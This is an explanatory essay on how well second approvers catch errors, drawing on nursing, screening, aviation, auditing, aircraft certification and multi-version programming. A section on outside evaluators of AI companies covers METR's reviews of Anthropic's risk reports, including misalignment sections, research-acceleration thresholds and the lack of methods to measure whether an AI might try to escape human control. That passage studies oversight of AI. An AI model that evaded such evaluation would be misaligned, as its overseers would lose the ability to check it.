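For *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama and colleagues searched for every relevant hospital study up to October 2018. Of the 983 results, 13 qualified. Only seven compared errors under double and single checking, while the rest recorded how often nurses followed the rule. The reviewers rated three of the 13 studies as good, and two of those three compared errors.

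None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, which would take a very large trial. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that nurses make an error in 20% to 25% of doses and that 1% to 4% of errors cause harm. If the figures are 20% and 2%, then 4 doses in 1,000 cause harm. Suppose double-checking cuts this to 3 in 1,000. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need roughly 55,000 doses with double-checking and as many without.

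In an Australian trial published in 1992, Kruse and colleagues compared medication errors when one or two nurses gave each dose. Nurses on three wards for elderly patients gave 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. One ward switched from two nurses to one, another switched from one to two, and the third used two throughout. The researchers recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. They did not count how often the errors harmed patients.

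That is a fall of 29%, or one fewer recorded error in about 1,160 doses. The second nurse spent about 17 hours per 1,000 doses, so avoiding each error took roughly 20 hours of nursing time. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that Kruse and colleagues questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically. They relied on patients' charts and voluntary incident reports to find errors. Researchers who watch nurses directly find errors in a fifth or more of doses, so the trial probably missed nearly all errors.

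A later hospital trial, of 5,238 insulin injections, had a worse flaw. Nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records for errors in the other group. This probably made double-checking look better than it was. Even so, the difference in error rates was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for nurses giving many injections each.

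Simulations avoid the problem of uncounted errors because the researchers know where the errors are. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018), 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a simulated patient. The researchers randomly assigned 21 pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and 22 pairs to give midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check. Each pair faced a wrong drug and a wrong dose.

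All of the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. Only 33% of the pairs noticed the wrong dose, even with researchers watching them, compared with 9% of the others. The study was too small to measure either difference precisely, and nurses may be warier of insulin than of midazolam. In some pairs, the first nurse raised a concern and the second gave false reassurance or hurried them along, so a second person can also talk the first out of a correct doubt.

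### How nurses double-check on the ward

Few of the older studies recorded whether the second nurse checked independently or had been primed, for example by hearing the drug's name first.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) summarises a 2021 study by Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University in Sydney and her colleagues. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' charts.

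Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses independently double-checked 36 of them (1%). The check was primed for 92.5% and incomplete or missing for 6.5%.

The researchers found 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses completed a required double-check and 71 per 100 when they skipped it or didn't finish it. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors in timing. After they adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, double-checking was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The result is good evidence that primed checks did little at this hospital. It provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because 36 doses are too few to judge them.

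In the same study, optional double-checks were associated with fewer errors. Nurses could choose whether to ask for one for 1,577 doses, and did so for 416. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others, and the difference remained after adjustment. Nurses were more likely to ask if they had less than two years' experience or were not multitasking. A second check may work better when the first nurse has a real doubt, or nurses who ask for help may be more careful anyway. Observation alone can't separate these explanations.

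Vague policies are part of the problem. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 hospital trusts in England. Of these, 63% required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do it or why independence mattered. One medication safety officer suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?" The second question makes the colleague read the label. The Sydney hospital's policy did explain the procedure, with a flow chart, but its nurses still checked independently only 1% of the time, so clearer wording is unlikely to be enough.

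*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the absence of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the main barriers to double-checking. Checks done under pressure can also miss errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognising the mistake.

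In Sydney, the checking nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each dose, or about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. A children's intensive-care unit in the United States tried dropping the second check. Over 40 months and 37,968 high-risk doses, its staff found no significant change in reported medication errors, deaths or length of stay. This is somewhat reassuring, but the unit counted only errors that staff reported, and few deaths depend on a single dose. Three English hospital trusts are now preparing to reduce routine double-checks in six clinical services, according to the trial registry ISRCTN (2026). That study will run until April 2028 and is meant to test whether a full randomised trial is practical.

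Before hospitals drop the second nurse altogether, they should consider that double-checks also help to prevent staff from stealing opioids and other controlled drugs, as Halligan and colleagues point out. All 82 English policies required a double-check for at least some of these drugs. A primed check that misses dosing errors could still deter a thief. The trials and ward studies measured errors, so they don't show how much theft the rule prevents.

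### A trial of properly independent checks

In March 2026, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues published *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a trial in which double-checking nurses had to check independently. They ran 41 two-hour simulations, each with two nurses from children's hospitals. The nurses did both single and double checking, in random order, and had 640 chances to catch a planted error.

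The last column of the table gives the share of errors a pair would catch if each nurse caught errors as often as a nurse checking alone and their mistakes were unrelated.

| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught with independent double-checks | Expected if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
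| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, the second nurse reduced the share of missed errors from about 34% to 22%. An independent second check would have reduced it to 11%, so the nurses got roughly half that benefit. If each nurse had been as careful in a pair as alone, the correlation between their mistakes would have been about 0.5, which corresponds to high dependence in the THERP method for nuclear plants.

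Experienced nurses came close to the ideal, but newer nurses gained nothing from having a partner. They did worse in pairs than alone, although the difference could easily be chance. If the drop was real, the nurses behaved differently in pairs, and the trial did find signs of social loafing, the shirking that Sagan described. Newer nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair.

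Westbrook's article for hospital managers says that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. That figure appears to describe each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together caught more errors than single nurses did. Any two-key rule could lower individual performance in the same way. Hiding the first person's answer from the second protects the second person's judgement, but both still know that somebody else is checking.

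The independent check also added about five minutes to each set of medicines, and the nurses overwhelmingly said it would not be feasible on a busy ward. Westbrook concludes that nurses should decide when they need a second check. She is leading a campaign to end the mandatory rule, and she co-wrote Koyama's review and several other studies in this field, so a large trial by a different group would be valuable.

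None of this evidence directly compares independent checking with checking together. The clearest comparison comes from a railway simulation. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) asked 198 people, working in pairs, to spot misrouted trains for 32 minutes. Pairs who checked independently identified the trains more accurately than pairs who checked together. People also did better when they only had to match items than when they had to analyse and combine information. In Douglass's simulation, too, nurses caught both planted errors more often with independent checks than with primed ones, though only 21 pairs were double-checking.

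### Why simulations and wards give different answers

The nurses in the 2026 trial encountered more than one planted error for every two doses, and they knew researchers were watching. A nurse on a ward may check hundreds of doses without encountering a dangerous mistake, which makes it harder to keep looking. The researchers also made sure the checks were independent, whereas nurses in Sydney almost never checked independently in practice.

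Simulations and observational studies also count different errors. In a simulation, researchers can count every planted error that a check catches. The observers in Sydney counted the errors that remained when the patient received the drug. These included any that nurses made after the check, such as setting the pump to the wrong rate, which even a perfect check of the syringe could not catch. Such late errors can be serious. In the simulated resuscitations, only 3% of departures from correct procedure happened while nurses were giving the drug, but they made up a third of the departures that contributed heavily to a clinically significant error.

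Fair comparisons are also hard to make in ward studies. Nurses in Sydney skipped or cut short only 231 of the required checks, and they may have done so for doses they considered safe. In a Finnish study of 1,058 doses, the odds of an error were less than half as high when nurses double-checked, but those nurses weren't randomly assigned to check or skip either. Researchers can adjust for a patient's age or a nurse's experience, but they can't easily adjust for a nurse's sense that something looks odd.

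The results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different kinds of check. When researchers made experienced nurses check independently, the second check caught about half of the errors that a single experienced nurse would have missed. The primed checks that nurses usually make had no measurable effect. An organisation that writes "two people must approve" into its rules should expect a result closer to that of the primed checks unless it also controls how the two people check.

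### Giving the second person something to look for

A specific instruction can help more than a general request to check. In a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, the second nurse had a checklist and a drug meant for a different patient. Nurses noticed the wrong patient 15% of the time with an ordinary checklist and 80% of the time when the checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists this result among detection rates that run as high as 95%. These rates vary too widely for a single percentage to describe how well double-checks work.

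The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, uses such findings to defend the practice. Its reply to Koyama's review, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, accepts that good studies are scarce but recommends independent checks for selected uses, such as high-risk drugs. Westbrook would let nurses decide whether to double-check. Both oppose routinely checking everything twice. They disagree mainly about whether a hospital should require any independent checks when the evidence is so limited. The 2026 trial partly supports each side, because it found a large benefit for experienced nurses and none for newer ones.

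Pfeiffer (2020) points out that noise in the room or a confusing drug label can mislead two conscientious nurses, even if they check independently. Noise does not affect a barcode scanner, and the scanner does not read the label as a person does. In a study of 12 rural American hospitals, 9 of 10 observed errors reached the patient where there was a double-check, compared with 16 of 23 where there was a single check and 4 of 12 where there was barcode scanning. These numbers are far too small to rank the methods, but they fit Pfeiffer's argument that a different kind of check can avoid a shared source of error.

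A second person can also help by thinking about the whole case. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* reports a randomised trial in six emergency departments with 1,680 patients, in which systematic cross-checking between doctors reduced adverse events by 40%. Emergency doctors often manage patients alone, so a colleague may suggest a diagnosis or test that the first doctor hadn't considered. But Bejaimal and Cheung (2018) explain in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* that most of the reduction was in near misses, errors that could have hurt a patient but did not. The trial is therefore better evidence that doctors caught mistakes than that they prevented injuries.

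### An AI system beside the radiologist

Breast screening is unusually good for testing the value of a second opinion, because most missed cancers eventually become apparent. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear result but before the next screening. Researchers can count interval cancers to see whether a new way of reading mammograms misses more cancers.

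The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The AI system therefore replaced the second reader for most women in that group.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
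|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group also made 44% fewer readings. The most important test was the number of interval cancers, published in January 2026. Screening can look better because it finds slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble, but a worse procedure should lead to more interval cancers. The trial established that the AI procedure was not meaningfully worse on this measure. The AI group had fewer interval cancers, but the difference could be due to chance.

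The AI system marked suspicious areas on the scan and showed its score to the radiologist, who made the decision. It was therefore not an independent approver, and its output primed the human check. Priming seems to have done no overall harm here, perhaps because the system drew attention to things the radiologist might have missed, whereas a nurse who says "this is morphine" gives a colleague a conclusion to agree with. A low score might have made some radiologists less careful, but any cancers they missed as a result would be among the interval cancers, which did not increase.

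These results come from one country and one AI system. They support using AI on one narrow task, where developers could train the system on many past scans with known outcomes. Approving payments is harder because fraudsters, unlike tumours, can adapt to the check, and approvers usually don't learn within two years which decisions were wrong.

### The second pilot

Airliners have two pilots, one flying and one monitoring. This arrangement resembles the strong version of the two-person rule, because each pilot can see the instruments and has the training to recognise a mistake. It still fails often. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) reports on 60 flights observed from the cockpit.

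They recorded 899 deviations from proper procedure, with an average of 15 per flight and a range of 1 to 38. Of these, 391 involved monitoring, 194 involved checklists and 314 involved other operating procedures. Nearly two-thirds were therefore in the two activities meant to catch errors. Not every deviation was a mistake in itself, and the totals don't measure how likely the second pilot is to miss a dangerous one.

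Several checks can fail in a row. One airline flew a mixed fleet of Boeing 737s, and only a few of the aircraft required the first officer to set the pressurisation system to flight mode after starting the engines. On one flight the first officer left this step out, perhaps from habit. The pilots then went through two more checklists that told them to verify that panel, and Berman and Dismukes saw them miss the wrong setting each time. Like the crews at Minot, the pilots could have caught the error by looking.

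Aviation, like medicine, has few direct comparisons of one checker with two. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found nine studies outside healthcare, two of them in aviation. None of the nine showed that two people detected errors better than one. Most were of only fair quality, and several used tasks such as proofreading, so they are weak evidence against having a second pilot. A second pilot also shares the work and can take over if the first falls ill.

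A second pilot is also a safeguard against deliberate harm by the other, but only while both are in the cockpit. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked the door and deliberately flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Within days, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, which usually meant that a flight attendant would come in when one pilot left.

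Such an attendant could open the door for the returning pilot and might discourage an attack, but would probably not recognise a subtle wrong input in time. The arrangement therefore does not meet the strong definition of a two-person rule, even though it puts two people in the cockpit. Critics also argued that it brought new risks because the door stayed open longer and more people had access to the controls, which is similar to Sagan's objection to extra guards. In 2016 EASA relaxed its recommendation and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. The Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017.

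Aircraft makers have explored letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which would allow long flights with smaller crews. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that, with present cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The researchers' concerns included the loss of cross-checking and the risk of a lone pilot becoming drowsy or incapacitated. The resting pilot would remain on board, but may need several minutes after waking to think clearly and work out what the aircraft is doing.

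## What happens when approvers depend on those they approve

Unlike the nurses and pilots in these studies, some approvers have a reason to let mistakes through on purpose, because the party they check hires them, pays them or decides whether they keep their job. A field experiment in India measured the effect of this dependence by changing who hired and paid the checkers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

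Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. A bad report can lead to a fine or closure, but the factory chose and paid the auditor.

The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably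 invented readings. Forcing factories to change auditors did not help, because they could choose another lenient one.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for 2009 and 2010. They picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from technical colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later. The colleges audited a different class of factory, so they did not compete with the auditors for work. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

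Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. There, 29% of audits wrongly reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut that figure by 80%, to about 6%. For particulates, fine particles that damage the lungs, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. They therefore passed at least 88% of the violators.

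In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under one system with its work under the other, so it did not come from attracting more honest or more skilled firms.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system, according to a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

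The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some non-randomised evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe even an auditor it had not chosen. If factories still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business, and if the fee were too low, auditors could not afford to take the samples. The higher fee was probably not just a reward for honesty, because it gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more on average, while doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more.

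These results come from small and medium-sized factories in two regions, and around three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a levy on factories.

Back-checks suit work that auditors repeat often. A team may audit up to 15 factories a year. If it faked its readings at all 15, and each factory had an independent 20% chance of a second visit, the team would have only a 3.5% chance of avoiding every second visit. An approver who makes one large decision every few years, such as whether a new type of aircraft is safe, would have an 80% chance of avoiding a check at the same rate.

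### Sincere bias and the fall of Arthur Andersen

Conflicts of interest can lead auditors to file reports they know are false, such as results for samples they never took, but they can also distort the judgement of people who are trying to be accurate. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes experiments in which volunteers were placed on the buyer's or the seller's side and valued a fictional company. The researchers compared what the volunteers said publicly on behalf of their side with what they concluded privately. The private judgements leaned towards the volunteers' own side even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their biased assessments.

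If that is right, screening approvers for honesty won't remove the bias, and asking them whether they feel influenced won't reveal it. Two approvers who work for the same client may also be biased in the same direction without discussing it, so their errors would be correlated. The experiments show that this bias exists, but they don't establish how large it is among professional auditors who could lose their licences.

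The best-known case among professionals is Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen partners discussed in February 2001 whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Andersen also had its own second approver, a group of specialists whom audit teams consulted on difficult questions. When one of them, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

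*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without noticing. This may describe some partners at Andersen, Enron's auditor, but one case isn't enough to distinguish sincere bias from greed, and Enron also misled the firm.

There is also evidence that auditors resist such pressure. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that such a company will survive should warn investors, but the warning can frighten off lenders and lose the auditor a client. The researchers found no sign that auditors who earned higher fees were less willing to give the warning, and concluded that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

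Andersen's fate shows how severe that penalty can be. Clients left the firm, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. The threat of such a penalty had not prevented the audit failure. Tens of thousands of employees bore the loss, while the careers of the partners who handled Enron depended on that one client.

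The warnings in the 2002 study are also unusually easy to judge afterwards, because everyone can see whether the company went bankrupt. Many other accounting decisions are harder for outsiders to judge. Scientific American describes accountability as most promising where other people can observe the outcome and expect care and accuracy. Auditors also earn a good reputation by giving customers what they want. Investors generally want strict auditors, but Gujarat's factories wanted lenient ones, and hardly anybody else examined the reports.

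American companies still pay their own auditors, even after the reforms that followed Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under an oversight board and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator recommended it, as Duflo and colleagues note.

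### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of each new airliner and certify every finished aircraft as fit to fly. It delegates much of this work to employees of the manufacturers. A Boeing engineer with this authority can examine Boeing's test results and accept them on the FAA's behalf, while relying for a salary on the company the FAA is meant to check.

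Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX brought this arrangement under scrutiny. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. In both crashes, flight-control software had pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a congressional investigation of the 737 MAX listed "conflicted representation" among five main factors. The investigators found several instances in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf did not alert the agency to possible safety or certification problems, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

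The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also describes an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among respondents who acted for the FAA, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't measure how many gave in to pressure. But an approver who is afraid to report pressure may also be afraid to refuse, and may not admit that fear in their employer's survey.

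The majority party's staff on the House Transportation Committee wrote the report, so it is not a bipartisan finding. Whistleblowers later gave a similar account to the Senate Commerce Committee, saying that managers had not listened to engineers with relevant expertise. The Senate committee reported that the FAA was still investigating undue pressure in the delegation programme.

Working directly for the FAA did not guarantee independence either, and ending delegation would have left the agency's managers in place. Axios quotes the House report as finding that FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In a survey, FAA employees said they thought management cared more about helping the industry reach its goals.

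Congress changed the programme in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each employee whom a manufacturer proposes for this work and give them an FAA adviser to consult. The law also bars the manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with these employees, but the manufacturer still pays them. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law concluded that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking used to decide who is furloughed first.

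The FAA had also taken back the task of issuing the certificates that finished aircraft need before delivery, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of the task, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. If the FAA's inspectors keep finding more defects in their weeks than Boeing's staff find in theirs, Boeing's staff may be too lenient. This comparison would be stronger if the weeks were assigned at random and Boeing did not know the schedule in advance.

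The case for delegation rests on expertise and capacity. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than most outsiders, and an independent inspector who doesn't understand a flight-control system will miss its faults. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls delegation nearly universal among manufacturers. Flying also became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated work, so two crashes can't establish that delegation does more harm than good.

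These reasons support using Boeing's engineers more strongly than they support letting Boeing set their pay. Gujarat's auditors were private firms under both systems, and they became far more honest after a central fund paid them and somebody rechecked their work. A levy on manufacturers could pay the engineers who act for the FAA, and FAA staff could repeat a random sample of their checks. Engineers who expected to return to ordinary jobs at Boeing would still have some reason to please it.

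### Outside evaluators of AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their models and safety practices. These evaluators depend on the company less than its own staff do, but they still need its cooperation. One of the best-documented examples is the work of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic can train or release a model without METR's consent, so METR does not hold a second key. Gujarat's auditors could not block anything either, but they reported to a regulator that could close a factory. METR's influence depends mostly on what it publishes, so who controls publication matters a great deal.

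Anthropic chooses its evaluators. It asks that they have expertise and hold no equity in the company, and a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR took no payment for its largest review but received free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models. It used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

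Three METR reviews in autumn 2026 had different terms of access and publication: the evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

| Review | What METR could examine | What Anthropic could do to the text |
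|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it before METR signed off |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report, October | The internal version of the report | Veto publication or remove any part; it removed nothing |
| Speed of AI research, November | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Remove non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

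By November METR could see far more, but readers could check less of its reasoning. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Anthropic redacted material from the public version, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. This is much better than silent editing, but no outside researcher can repeat the analysis from the public version.

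METR used its access to challenge the company. Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version, which METR also read, was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it understated how close to 2 Anthropic thought the speedup might be.

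This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for such acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't prove that the review caused the announcement.

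METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access a few months later. In Gujarat's old system, by contrast, a strict auditor could expect to lose the client.

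Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges notes that METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges says METR's staff of about 35 is far too small to oversee a company with thousands of employees, and describes the free tokens METR receives as a form of payment. The essay also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme financed by a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Of these objections, Gyges considers the social ties the most serious, and Anthropic's ability to withdraw METR's access at any time the least serious.

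Dependence on access is still the hardest criticism to answer. Money is probably less of a problem than the essay suggests, since METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. Independence also depends on who the donors are, though. The critical reviews are good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but an evaluator may criticise a company's wording and still hesitate to reach a conclusion that might end its access. The public record would also look better than the truth if a company vetoed an unfavourable review and nobody outside heard of it.

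The Gujarat reforms would be difficult to copy for AI even if another body selected and paid the evaluators. An engineer can remeasure the particulates from a chimney ten days later and compare the two numbers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about risk aren't yet standardised enough for anyone to verify in this way. Cotra also argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and a back-check would not reveal which had been too lenient.

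*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full material, including the evidence it removed. That would give the evidence to readers whom Anthropic had not chosen and could not dismiss, though they would also need enough expertise to interpret it.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such state requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers covered by the law will not be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to invite reviewers. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and they were of little use while the factories chose and paid the auditors and nobody repeated the auditors'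 measurements.

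## Whether AI models make independent second approvers

Two approvers can be honest, separately paid and strangers to each other, and still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, found the same problem in computer programs. Engineers had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. This improves reliability only to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs.

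The researchers asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, then ran every program on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the test cases, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

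About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one student handled only one of these possibilities. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. They cautioned that the result might not hold for other programs.

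Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the initial screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle will hold them.

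Using a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those written with the same agent system failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of those written with different systems.

Majority voting still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 for one program to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote one like that. The worst groups of three failed on 419 cases because at least two of their members failed together on each one.

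### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and would mislead people too.

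The researchers also found that two models from the same company made more similar errors, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller dataset and 7 in the larger. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, being from the same company made no clear difference. In all three datasets, the more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors were, even if they came from different companies.

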